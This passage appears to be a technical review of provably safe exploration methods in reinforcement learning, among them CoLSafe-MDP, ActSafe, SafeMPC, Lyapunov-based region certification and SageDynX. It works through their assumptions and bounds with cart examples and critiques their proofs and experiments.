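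When moves are known and deterministic, checking whether the agent has a way back is an easy graph search. Turchetta and co-workers used this in 2016 to extend SafeOpt's certification of safe settings to finite decision problems, with Gaussian process error bars on each state's safety. Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP (2020) first explores to enlarge the certified area, then maximises reward inside it, and its final policy is provably near-optimal. Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements.

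Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the two phases but replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety g(s) of a state from the measurements taken within a distance λ of it. If all N of these count equally, the half-width of the error bar is

L·λ + σ·(√(1+N)/N)·√( 2 ln(2S·√(1+N)/δ) ),

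where L limits the slope of g and σ is the noise level. A new measurement changes only the running sums of nearby states, so each update takes the same time however much data the rover has. The drawback is the term L·λ, which allows for differences between neighbours and never shrinks. With the settings of their first test (400 states, L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05), the half-width is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 0.08.

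The rover certifies new states by SafeOpt's rule, with the slope limit L, but only if it can reach them from the certified area and return through certified states. Murali and colleagues prove that, if L is correct and the starting area is safe, the rover never enters an unsafe state, with probability at least 1−δ. Exploration ends after a finite number of moves, and the final policy's value is within 2β̄/(1−γ) of the best, where β̄ is a chosen accuracy above L·λ. With γ = 0.99, the gap cannot be set below 16, while the value itself can be at most 100 if the highest reward is 1.

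On a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, where one sixth of the cells were too steep, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations. SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. That violation does not contradict SNO-MDP's proof, because Murali and colleagues computed its error bars by multiplying the Gaussian process's standard deviation by a constant factor instead of one derived from a norm bound. They also report 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the first number cannot be a count of cells, since the map has only 1,600. Even with correct counts, the comparison would favour CoLSafe-MDP, because this version of SNO-MDP is designed to stop expanding the certified area once the best policy appears to lie inside it.

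## Exploring to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe

Murali and colleagues' rover enlarges its certified area before it collects any reward. An agent with a learned model of continuous dynamics can do something similar, but it certifies policies instead of places. At first it can run only its safe seed, which usually doesn't include the best policy. Each episode narrows the model's error bars, which lowers the pessimistic cost of other policies so that some of them fit the budget. Expansion means collecting data to certify more policies, whether or not the data help to earn reward.

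### How seeking reward can leave an agent stuck

The set of policies known to be safe sometimes grows even when the agent only pursues reward. Suppose the cart's agent is allowed to aim up to 40 cm to the right of the centre and earns more the closer it gets to the loading point. It will aim at 40 cm, where it will collect the data it needs to certify 41 cm as safe.

Suppose the reward counts deliveries, and the cart can approach the loading point slowly or fast. The slow approach earns 60 per episode, and the agent has already certified it as safe. The fast approach would earn 100 but requires braking hard just before the line. The agent has never braked hard, so in some of its plausible models the brakes barely work, and the pessimistic cost is 90, which exceeds the budget of 25.

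The agent could safely test the brakes in the middle of the track. But an episode of brake tests earns a reward of at most 10 under any plausible model, so an agent that seeks reward inside its safe set chooses the slow approach every time. It keeps learning about slow approaches but learns nothing about the brakes, so it never certifies the fast approach as safe.

Optimism, a standard remedy when there are no constraints, doesn't help here. An optimistic agent judges each policy by the highest reward it has under any plausible model. Brake tests look poor even by that measure, and the fast approach is outside the safe set. Vignola and colleagues note that under constraints, optimism alone may never enlarge the feasible set enough to include the best policy. Thompson sampling, where the agent draws a plausible model at random and plans as if it were true, has the same problem, according to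 As and colleagues.

OptPess-LP could use the fast approach in a randomly chosen 27% of episodes, because the average pessimistic cost would still be within budget. ActSafe (As et al.) uses deterministic policies, so it has to test the brakes instead.

### What ActSafe assumes

To their knowledge, As and colleagues were the first to prove that a model-based learning method for continuous states and actions is both safe in every episode and able to find a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. They assume the following.

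- The agent knows the reward and cost functions, which lie between 0 and R_max and between 0 and C_max.
- The dynamics have a slope of at most L_f, the cost has a slope of at most L_c, and all policies are continuous.
- The process noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, with the same standard deviation σ_w in every state component.
- The agent has a safe seed, S_0.
- Every component of the dynamics has norm at most B under a known, bounded kernel.

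The cart's cost jumps at the line, which violates the slope condition. The proof still holds because it depends only on how much the cost changes when the agent takes a different action in the same state, and the cart's cost is determined by its position alone.

### The rule that admits a policy

Let M_n be the set of functions that fit inside all the error bars so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is then

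P_n(π) = max over f̃ in M_n of J_c(π, f̃).

The agent also needs to compare a new policy π with a policy π′ that it already knows. ActSafe measures the distance between them as

D(π, π′) = E_{π′} [ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ( min{ L_c·‖π(s_t) − π′(s_t)‖, 2C_max } + T·C_max·min{ L_f·‖π(s_t) − π′(s_t)‖/σ_w, 1 } ) ].

The average is over episodes in which the real system follows π′. Acting differently can change the cost of the present step, and the term with L_c accounts for this. It also shifts the next state, which can change the cost of all remaining steps. The term with L_f bounds that change by the same argument about overlapping bell curves used for model error. Together, the two terms give J_c(π, f) ≤ J_c(π′, f) + D(π, π′).

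The set of policies that the agent may run then grows by the rule

S_n = S_{n−1} ∪ { π : P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d for some π′ in S_{n−1} }.

If the budget is 25 and a known policy has a pessimistic cost of 18, the margin is 7, so the agent may add every policy within a distance of 7 to the safe set.

In a simple example, a cart's state is its position, and each policy aims every next position at one fixed point. If two policies aim at points a distance x apart, their landing points also differ by x. With 300 steps and gusts of 5 cm, D is 300 × 300 × x/(5 cm), or 18,000 for each centimetre. With a margin of 7, the aim can therefore move only 4 micrometres, and even with the full budget of 25 it can move only 14. Yet the true cost hardly changes until the cart aims within about 15 cm of the line.

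D ignores states that π′ never visits, so a policy can behave very differently in those states and still be close to π′. A richer class of policies can therefore offer shortcuts that the fixed aiming points do not.

Related methods use a learned model to certify a region of states and enlarge it as data arrive. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes similar difficulties with these methods, which often need an initial safe policy or region and are conservative because of slope limits, grids and uncertainty margins.

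### Uncertainty first, reward later

ActSafe has two stages. In each of the first n* episodes, it chooses the policy and the model that solve

maximise E_{π, f̃} [ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ‖σ_{n−1}(s_t, π(s_t))‖ ] over all π in S_n and all f̃ in M_n.

The agent runs the safe policy under which it expects to encounter the most epistemic uncertainty, then refits the model and enlarges the safe set. In the brake example, the agent soon knows the slow approach well, so it comes to prefer brake tests even though they earn little reward.

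The agent plans with the plausible model in which the policy encounters the most uncertainty, so it never underestimates how much it could learn from that policy.

After n* episodes, the agent switches to maximizing reward. The theorem concerns π̃_n, the policy in S_n with the highest worst-case reward across the plausible models. The practical algorithm instead judges each policy by its best-case reward across those models, and it keeps learning.

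Much of this comes from earlier algorithms without safety constraints. H-UCRL (Sebastian Curi and co-workers, 2020) chooses a policy together with an optimistic model from inside the error bars to earn reward. OPAX (Bhavya Sukhija and co-workers, 2023) explores by seeking model uncertainty instead of reward. ActSafe adds the restriction to S_n, whose growth rule follows SafeOpt, and its analysis uses several lemmas from the H-UCRL and OPAX papers. Unlike SafeOpt, ActSafe does not try to pick out the data that would certify new policies, so the cart's agent studies the left half of the track as thoroughly as the right, although the loading point is on the right.

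### Why every policy is safe

The safety proof takes a few lines. Assume the calibration event, so that f is in M_n for every n. The policies in S_0 are safe by assumption. Suppose all policies in S_{n−1} are safe, and let π be a policy that the agent adds in episode n. The rule provides a policy π′ with P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d, so

J_c(π, f) ≤ J_c(π′, f) + D(π, π′) ≤ P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

By induction, every policy in every S_n is safe. The agent runs only policies from these sets, so with probability at least 1−δ it meets the budget in every episode.

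This argument does not depend on n*. Safety holds from the first episode, however long the agent explores and whether or not it finds a good policy.

### What the agent can reach

The second half of the theorem concerns reward. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that can learn the cost of any safe policy to within ε. Starting from R_0 = S_0, this imaginary agent expands H times:

R_h = R_{h−1} ∪ { π : J_c(π′, f) + D(π, π′) ≤ d − ε for some π′ in R_{h−1} }.

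As and colleagues prove that for all n ≥ n*, with probability at least 1−δ,

J_r(π̃_n, f) ≥ (highest J_r(π, f) over all π in R_H) − ε.

The argument works in rounds. The agent always runs the policy in the set that it expects to encounter the most uncertainty, so once that policy encounters little, the agent knows the cost of every policy in the set to within ε. It can then add every neighbouring policy whose cost is at least ε below the limit. After H rounds the set covers R_H, and one more round makes the reward estimates accurate.

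The best safe policy may still lie outside R_H. One reason is that every intermediate policy must also be safe. Suppose there is a gap in the rail before the loading point. A slow cart stops before the gap, a fast cart rolls over it, and a medium-speed cart gets stuck outside the safe zone. If only the speed can vary and each expansion changes it slightly, the agent never gets from the slow speed to the fast one, even though both are safe.

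The best policy also tends to have a cost equal to the budget d, while R_H leaves out new policies whose cost exceeds d − ε. R_H allows only a finite number of expansions, H, and many may be needed. In the cart example with a fixed aiming point, if d = 25, ε = 5 and the seed aims at the centre with almost no cost, each expansion moves the aim by at most 11 micrometres. It therefore takes about 73,000 expansions to reach a point 19 cm inside the line.

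The same ε limits both the loss of reward and the safety margin, so it must be smaller than the budget d. In one of the Gaussian-process experiments by As and colleagues, a pendulum has a speed limit and the budget is zero. Because costs are never negative, R_H then contains only the seed, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than the best policy in the seed.

### How many episodes expansion takes

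The number of episodes n* is the smallest integer that satisfies

n*/(Γ_{n*}·β_{n*}⁴) ≥ (H+1)·T⁶·C⁴·G/ε²,

where C = (1 + √d_s)·max{C_max, R_max, σ_0}/σ_w, G = d_s·σ_0²/ln(1 + σ_0²/σ_w²), and σ_0 is the model's uncertainty before any data.

After N episodes, the error in a policy's cost is proportional to T³/√N, so reducing the error to ε requires N proportional to T⁶/ε². Two of the three factors of T in the error come from the cost-difference bound, which grows with T². The third appears because the agent plans its exploration in an optimistic model, which can also be wrong.

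The neural network experiments by As and colleagues use episodes of T = 1,000 steps, so T⁶ is 10¹⁸. Their Safety Gym tasks have a budget of 25, and ε must be smaller than that, so T⁶/ε² is more than 1.6 × 10¹⁵. A standard training run has 5 million steps, or 5,000 episodes.

The table shows the calculation of the full bound for the cart with T = 300, ε = 5 and 73,000 expansions. Lengths are in units of 50 cm, so σ_w = 0.1, and σ_0, C_max and R_max are all 1. β and Γ are set to their values after a single observation with B = 2, although both grow with more data.

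| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| T⁶/ε² | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 2.9 × 10¹³ |
| C⁴, with C = 20 | 160,000 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| G | 0.22 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| β⁴·Γ, with β = 5.26 and Γ = 2.31 | 1,770 | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| H + 1 | 73,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

At one episode per second, this would take about 300 million times the age of the universe. This number of episodes is an upper bound, and the agent may need far fewer, but nobody has proved that. Vignola and colleagues' sharper cost-difference bound, which drops the factor 1 + √d_s, would reduce the number only by a factor of 16.

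The theorem in the main text gives a smaller n* than the proof in the appendix, because the theorem's definition of C leaves out the division by σ_w. With σ_w = 0.1, the omission reduces n* by a factor of at least 10,000.

For n* to exist at every accuracy, n must grow faster than Γ_n·β_n⁴. Since β_n² grows like Γ_n, Γ_n must grow more slowly than the cube root of n, and growth only slightly slower than √n is still too fast. Vignola and colleagues state the same requirement as an assumption. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition. With the best known growth exponent for Matérn kernels, m/(2ν + m), a cart with three inputs (m = 3) needs a smoothness ν above 3, so the common choice of ν = 2.5 is slightly too small.

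An inequality in the last lemma of the proof is also reversed, as if Γ and β decreased as the agent collects more data. The theorem still holds because each of the H + 1 rounds ends by episode n*, and until then Γ and β are no larger than the values in the condition.

### Can the agent compute its safe set?

The rule for S_n depends on D(π, π′), which the agent cannot compute because it is an average over episodes on the real system, whose dynamics the agent doesn't know. As and colleagues call the rule difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces, but more computing power alone would not solve the problem. The agent would have to estimate D by running π′ many times and then allow for sampling error, which the proof does not account for.

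There is a simple repair. Instead of averaging over the states that π′ visits, the agent can take the worst state and multiply by T:

D̄(π, π′) = T · max over s of ( min{ L_c·‖π(s) − π′(s)‖, 2C_max } + T·C_max·min{ L_f·‖π(s) − π′(s)‖/σ_w, 1 } ).

This needs only the two policies and the constants L_c, L_f, C_max and σ_w. D̄ is never smaller than D, so the safety proof still holds. The second half of the theorem also holds if R_H is defined using D̄ as well. The reachable set may then be smaller, because two policies count as close only if their actions are similar in every state, including those π′ never visits. For carts with a fixed aiming point, D̄ and D are equal.

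The practical version of ActSafe avoids distances altogether. It replaces S_n with

Ŝ_n = { π : J_c(π, f̃) ≤ d for every f̃ in Q_n },

where Q_n contains all functions inside the latest error bars. On the calibration event every policy in Ŝ_n is safe by the worst-case inequality alone, without slope limits or neighbouring policies.

As and colleagues justify the replacement differently. They state without proof, including in the version published at ICLR 2025, that Ŝ_n is contained in S_n and therefore inherits its safety. Under their definition of S_n, the containment does not hold. Suppose the cart's seed aims at the centre, and a hundred episodes have narrowed the error bars in the middle of the track. A policy that aims 1 cm further right then has a pessimistic cost of practically zero, so it belongs to Ŝ_n. But a hundred expansions of at most 14 micrometres each have moved the edge of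 S_n by no more than 1.4 mm, so the policy is outside S_n.

The statement would be true if the definition allowed π′ to be any policy, not only a member of S_{n−1}. Then π could be its own neighbour at distance zero, and S_n would include every policy that passes the direct test. The safety proof would still work, because P_n(π′) bounds the cost of π′ whether or not the agent has certified it before.

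The expansion result does not carry over so easily. Any part of a safe set is safe, but it need not grow.

Two steps of the expansion proof fail for Ŝ_n. First, the proof relies on a safe set that never shrinks, but a policy can drop out of Ŝ_n when new data shift or widen the latest error bars. Second, it relies on similar policies having similar costs, which is true under the real dynamics. But the functions in Q_n can be arbitrarily jagged between the upper and lower error bars, so a slightly different policy can have a much higher pessimistic cost.

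Both steps can be fixed if the agent keeps its seed and every policy that has ever passed the test, discards plausible functions steeper than L_f, and uses D̄ to define what is reachable. A neighbour's pessimistic cost is then at most P_n(π′) + D̄(π, π′), and the original argument holds with the same n*. The published algorithm does none of this, so its expansion guarantee applies only to an idealised agent.

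ActSafe assumes only that the seed is safe under the true dynamics. If the initial error bars are wide, even the seed can fail the test, and Ŝ_n may be empty. The agent then has to run the seed, relying on the assumption that it is safe, until the error bars narrow. Vignola and colleagues rule this out with a stronger assumption about the initial model.

The experiments only approximate the direct test, so the safety proof does not cover them. With Gaussian processes, As and colleagues simulate random trajectories for each sequence of actions and take the highest cost among them. They also apply a large penalty to any cost above the budget instead of enforcing the budget as a strict limit. The version with neural networks uses a tuned uncertainty penalty.

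### Exploring without giving up reward

A long first stage that ignores reward is a drawback on a machine that is supposed to be working. The theorem bounds only simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy, and Wendl and colleagues point out that ActSafe may perform poorly while it explores. Their algorithm, SOOPER, seeks reward and uncertainty together, and they bound its regret over all episodes.

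Combining the two requires deciding how much information is worth. In the example with the brakes, the slow approach earns at least 50 more reward per episode than the tests. If the bonus for the tests' extra uncertainty is smaller than that difference, the agent never runs them. If the bonus is very large, the agent keeps testing long after it has learned enough. Vignola and colleagues criticise bonuses for this sensitivity to tuning.

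Vignola and colleagues instead make exploration a constraint. The agent chooses the most rewarding policy among those that look safe and encounter at least a required amount of uncertainty. The cart can therefore make slow deliveries as long as it still learns enough from them. After that, it must choose a more informative policy, such as one that tests the brakes. They prove that their algorithm also stops after finitely many episodes with a near-optimal policy.

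## Guarantees that hold at every time step

A budget on expected cost does not rule out a crash, so a machine that cannot survive its first crash needs a stronger guarantee, of the form

Pr( s_t ∈ X and a_t ∈ U for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where X contains the permitted states and U the permitted actions. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, call this property δ-safety. One probability covers the machine's whole working life. In a longer version of the work, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with the chance constraints common in control engineering, which limit the probability of a violation at each time step separately.

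### A plan that always leads back

The SafeMPC algorithm is a form of model predictive control. At every time step, it plans a short sequence of actions from the current state and carries out only the first one.

SafeMPC needs a controller known to be safe in part of the state space, called X_safe. For the cart, this could be a gentle push towards the centre that works whenever the cart is slow and within 20 cm of the centre. The 2018 version requires this controller to keep the cart in X_safe, while the 2019 version only requires it to keep the cart between the lines.

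SafeMPC also splits the dynamics into f = h + g, where h is an approximate physical model and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process learns g and provides error bars on its estimate.

Planning starts from the current state, which the controller knows exactly. After one push, the next state lies somewhere in a small region around the prediction. For the second push, the controller has to predict where every state in that region could go. Let p be the centre of the region and l the largest distance from p to its edge. The controller moves and stretches the region according to a linear approximation of h, then adds a box to cover the remaining errors. In each state component the box has half-width

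β_n·σ_n(p, u) + L_g·l + L_∇h·l²/2.

The first term is the error bar at the centre. The second allows for changes in g across the region, and L_g bounds the slope of g. The third covers the curvature of h, and L_∇h bounds how fast the slope of h changes.

The exact shape of the resulting region is complicated, so the controller encloses it in an ellipsoid. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, and the controller can check whether an ellipsoid stays on the safe side with one short formula per boundary line. The drawback is that the enclosing region becomes wider than necessary, because the smallest ellipsoid around a four-dimensional box extends twice as far as the box along each axis, and the controller adds such an ellipsoid at every step.

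The controller repeats this for T steps and accepts the plan only if every region lies inside X, every action is permitted and the last region lies inside X_safe. It then carries out the first action and keeps the rest of the plan in reserve. If it finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it follows the reserve plan back to X_safe, where the known controller takes over. (SOOPER also falls back on a cautious policy, but it decides when to switch by expected cost.)

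The safety proof is an induction over time steps. The cart starts in X_safe, and at every later step it either has a new plan that leads back to X_safe or is still following an old one. New data cannot invalidate the old plan because, on the calibration event, the error bars used to compute it contain the true dynamics.

### How the regions widen

With one state component and no curvature, the half-width r_t of the region follows

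r_{t+1} = a·r_t + e, so r_T = e·(a^T − 1)/(a − 1),

where e is the half-width of the error bar and a is a growth factor. Suppose h has slope 1 and L_g is 0.3. If the plan is a fixed list of pushes, a is 1.3.

Feedback reduces the growth. The controller plans a push that depends on where in the region the cart turns out to be, u = k + K·(x − p), instead of a fixed push. Suppose one unit of push moves the cart by one unit and K = −0.6. The slope of the known part then falls from 1 to 0.4. The contribution of the unknown part rises slightly to 0.3 × √(1 + 0.6²) ≈ 0.35, because the push now also varies across the region. The two add up to a = 0.75. The table shows the half-width for e = 1 cm.

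| Growth factor | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 cm | 3.1 cm | 3.8 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.3 | 1 cm | 9 cm | 43 cm | 87 m |

With fixed pushes, the region is wider than the track after 14 steps. Feedback cannot always prevent this. In this example, no choice of K brings the growth factor below 1 if L_g is above 0.71.

Koller and colleagues therefore offer a second version that also linearises the learned estimate of g. This version needs slope limits only for known functions, such as μ_n and σ_n, and its regions can be narrower. In either version, the controller has to predict only the few steps it needs to get back to X_safe, not a whole episode of 300 steps.

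### Tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole

In the first test, a weak motor had to keep a simulated half-metre pendulum upright. The physical model h left out friction and assumed too small a mass. The agent began with 25 measurements from the safe set and made 300 more, restarting each time from a state of its choice. With a horizon of T = 1, it could go only one step beyond the safe set and soon stopped learning. A horizon of T = 4 gave the most information. At T = 5, the last region was at first often too wide to fit into the safe set. T = 4 was also best when the agent explored for 200 steps without restarts.

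In the second test, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop 40 cm before the end. Each setting had eight episodes of 50 steps, repeated six times, for a total of 48 attempts. Both methods planned H steps ahead to estimate performance. The comparison method used approximate chance constraints, and only SafeMPC required a two-step return plan that began with the same action as the performance plan.

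| H | Failures without a return plan | Failures with SafeMPC | Final cost without a return plan | Final cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averaged over successful attempts only, which makes the method that crashes look better than it is. With H = 5, the comparison method did not account for the later effects of its actions. With H = 15, it seems to have crashed mostly because the solver found no acceptable plan and the method had no fallback.

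If the attempts were independent, 48 without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 6%. The experiments also used a constant width of 2 instead of the β_n from the proof, and the cart's safe controller was obtained by linearising the true dynamics, which a real agent would not know. The results are good evidence that a return plan is valuable, but they do not test the theorem.

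Koller and colleagues plan performance and safety together because correcting unsafe actions after choosing them can leave an agent stuck. In their example, an agent at position 0 would get the highest reward by moving to −1, which is unsafe. A filter that picks the nearest safe action keeps the agent at 0 forever, although moving to +1 is safe and also gives a reward.

### Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

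SafeMPC takes the safe set as given, while *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts from a small safe region and enlarges it. The method uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers v throughout the set of states with v ≤ c, a system that starts in this set never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal. Such a set is called a region of attraction. Natural candidates for v are mechanical energy and the total future cost under the current policy, which falls as each step's cost is incurred.

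The agent does not know the next state exactly, so it uses the highest value of v that the error bars allow. It also cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and adds a margin for the gaps:

v(μ_n(x, π(x))) + L_v·β_n·σ_n(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ·τ, where L_Δ = L_v·L_f·(1 + L_π) + L_v.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_v, L_f and L_π bound the slopes of v, the dynamics and the policy. If the condition holds at every grid point with v ≤ c and the calibration event occurs, then the set of all states with v ≤ c is a region of attraction.

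If all three slope limits are 1, then L_Δ is 3, so τ = 0.01 requires a margin of 0.03. The test always fails close to the goal, where v(x) is below 0.03, because v cannot be negative and so cannot fall by 0.03. In that region, the proof relies on the assumption that the initial policy is safe.

The grid also limits the method to small systems. If each state component runs from −1 to 1, the example needs 40,000 grid points for two components and 26 billion for four.

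Inside the certified region, the agent may try any action whose worst plausible next state is still inside, and then return to its current policy. It chooses the state and action where it is most uncertain about the next value of v. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that after finitely many measurements, the agent can safely explore everything that a hypothetical agent could explore if it learned these values to within ε. This result assumes that the agent can measure at any state in the region, by resetting the system or driving it there, but on a real machine some of those states may be out of reach. The safety guarantee does not depend on this assumption.

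Finding the policy with the largest region is intractable, so the practical version trains a neural network policy first and then computes its certified region. If the region has shrunk, the agent can go back to the previous policy. This approach keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

On a simulated pendulum, 50 measurements enlarged the region considerably, and the pendulum never fell. But the experiment again used a constant width of 2. With that width, as Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, the condition holds with high probability at each state separately, not at all states together. A region of attraction requires the condition to hold at all of its states.

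### Learning in one uninterrupted run

A drone in flight cannot reset itself to a chosen state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves safety and near-optimal performance for an agent that learns in a single run, without resets. An earlier method by Prajapat and co-workers also worked without resets, but it handled only unknown constraints and required the agent to know the dynamics exactly.

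The new algorithm, SageDynX, allows process noise up to a known bound η̃. It requires a safe set where a known policy can keep the system and where the agent can steer between any two states within a fixed time.

The agent runs only pessimistic policies, which satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set under every plausible model and every permitted sequence of noise. For comparison, it uses optimistic policies, which need to be safe under only one plausible model, but with a margin ε. On the calibration event, the optimistic policies include every policy that is safe with margin ε under the true model.

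The agent repeatedly solves an optimistic problem and a pessimistic problem. The optimistic problem gives the highest reward that any optimistic policy could earn under any plausible model, which is an upper bound on the reward of any truly safe policy with margin ε. The pessimistic problem gives the pessimistic policy with the highest guaranteed reward. Once the two rewards are close enough, the agent stops exploring and uses this pessimistic policy.

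Until then, the agent looks for a pessimistic policy that, under some plausible model, passes through a state with uncertainty of at least ε_d. The real system may never reach that state, because its dynamics differ from that model. But the agent can miss the state by a large distance only if the model was inaccurate somewhere along the path, where the agent has just collected data, so it learns something whether or not it arrives. It can replan as soon as it has an informative measurement, without first returning to the safe set.

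With probability at least 1−δ, SageDynX never violates a constraint, stops exploring after finitely many rounds, and returns a policy whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε of the best policy's reward. The comparison includes only policies over a horizon of H steps that have the margin ε and that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

The noise limits how small ε can be. The uncertainty threshold is

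ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(ε_c + η̃)·Σ_{k=0}^{H_c−1} (L + L_w)^k,

where ε_c is the accuracy the agent aims for in its measurements, L limits the slope of the system under a policy, L_w limits the slope of the error bars' width, and H_c is H plus the time needed to move within the safe set. Suppose L = 1, L_w = 0.1, H = 20, H_c = 31 and gusts never exceed 1 cm. The sum is about 182, so ε_d is at least 18 cm even if ε_c is practically zero. The proof then requires ε to be at least another 115 times larger, or about 21 metres. No policy can stay 21 metres inside lines that are one metre from the centre, so the performance guarantee is empty. The agent is still safe, since it runs only pessimistic policies. In a system without noise, ε can be as small as the user likes.

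Prajapat and colleagues also prove that, with a squared exponential kernel, any algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(m/2) measurements, where m is the number of state components. SageDynX needs at most about (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(2m). However, the lower bound comes from a system whose next state does not depend on its current one. Errors cannot build up in such a system, so the bound does not show whether the rapid growth with the horizon is avoidable.

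In simulations with ten random seeds per task, a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path and a racing car had to follow a track. SageDynX accumulated about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before pursuing reward. The second resembles ActSafe without resets. Neither the drone nor the car violated a constraint. Planning for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, within its 60-millisecond time step.

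These agents checked their plans against 15 sampled models instead of every plausible one, and left out the safety margin that the theory of sampling requires. The learning problem was also easier than the one in the theorem, because the car's model combined nine known features with unknown weights and the drone's combined 21. The drone also started with data from a grid across its whole permitted range, including places a cautious agent would not yet have visited.

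### How far safe exploration can reach

An agent needs data to learn where it is safe, but it can collect that data only where it already knows it is safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where exploration ends under this restriction. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraints and whose plausible next states all have an action in the zone. The paper's algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to rule out as many transitions as possible.

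Inside the zone, measurements rule out every transition except the true one. Outside it, the algorithm can rule out a transition only if no function with slope at most L both includes that transition and fits everything else that is known. Yang and colleagues prove that once a zone is the largest its model allows, it can grow only if the model improves outside it. Because all the data come from inside the zone, that improvement requires some form of continuity.

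The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the process therefore reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. The final zone can be smaller than the truly safe zone.

For example, suppose the cart's track slopes outwards, and the strongest push moves the cart back by a quarter of its distance from a mark at 80 cm. Beyond the mark, the cart slides off whatever the agent does. If the agent has explored up to position z, its strongest push from z + D takes the cart at most to

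z − (80 − z)/4 + L·D.

The agent can add the new stretch if this is no further out than z + D, so D can be at most (80 − z)/(4·(L − 1)). With L = 1.5, the zone grows by half the remaining distance each round. On a 1 cm grid, it stops growing at about 78 cm. With a more conservative L of 5, it stops at about 64 cm, and the agent can never safely find out that the next 16 cm are safe.

Yang and colleagues say that the largest reachable zone was an open question before their work, but Berkenkamp and colleagues had already answered it for a given Lyapunov function. Yang and colleagues don't need a Lyapunov function, but they assume that the system is deterministic, that the agent can start from any state, and that it can measure every transition in the zone exactly. Ruling out every impossible transition is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm uses a simpler test that may miss some. On classic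 control tasks, the algorithm reached equilibrium within a few iterations without violating a constraint.

### Hard limits and cost budgets compared

A guarantee for every time step is stronger than a budget on expected cost. In 950 of the thousand laboratories, the cart would never cross a line, so its expected cost would be zero, which meets any budget.

To guarantee safety at every time step, the agent needs a controller that can hold the system in a safe set from the start, and usually a lot of computation. SafeMPC and SageDynX repeatedly solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and Koller and colleagues kept at most 150 data points in their model to save time. Koller, Berkenkamp, Prajapat and their colleagues experimented on systems with two to six state components. Methods with a cost budget can train a neural network policy between episodes, which suits larger systems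 such as Vignola and colleagues' race car.

Process noise has opposite effects on the two kinds of proof. Koller, Berkenkamp and their colleagues assume there is none, as do Yang and colleagues, and SageDynX requires a bound on it. Gaussian gusts have no bound, but with probability at least 1−δ, all the gusts over N steps stay below σ_w·√(2 ln(N/δ)). This is 26 cm for gusts with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a hundred episodes and δ = 0.05. If a plan allows for a gust of that size at every step, with a growth factor of 0.75, its regions approach a half-width of 107 cm. They no longer fit between the lines, so the agent would need very short plans or stronger feedback.

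The proofs for expected cost, by contrast, rely on noise to limit the effect of model errors. Noise also changes how the bounds grow with plan length. Prajapat and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis with Gaussian noise gave a bound that grows polynomially, whereas their own bound, which relies on slope limits, grows exponentially when L is above 1.

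## Neural-network ensembles in place of the models in the proofs

Methods with a cost budget can handle race cars and camera images partly because their implementations do not use the Gaussian processes from the proofs. After the 5 million steps of one ActSafe training run, the kernel matrix K_n would have 25 trillion entries. As et al. and Wendl et al. therefore each give two versions of their algorithm, an idealised one for the theorems and a "deep" one that uses neural networks. The safety proofs hold for any model whose error bars contain the true dynamics, so they could also cover neural networks, but somebody would have to show that the networks' error bars have this property.

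Both deep versions use a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks f_1, …, f_M that learn the same task from different random starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the usual formulas for an ensemble's prediction and its disagreement:

μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ_i f_i(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ_i ‖f_i(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖².

ActSafe and SOOPER use the square root of such a variance as σ_n. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the idea is that the networks converge to the same predictions where they have data and disagree elsewhere.

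### Starting before the networks know anything

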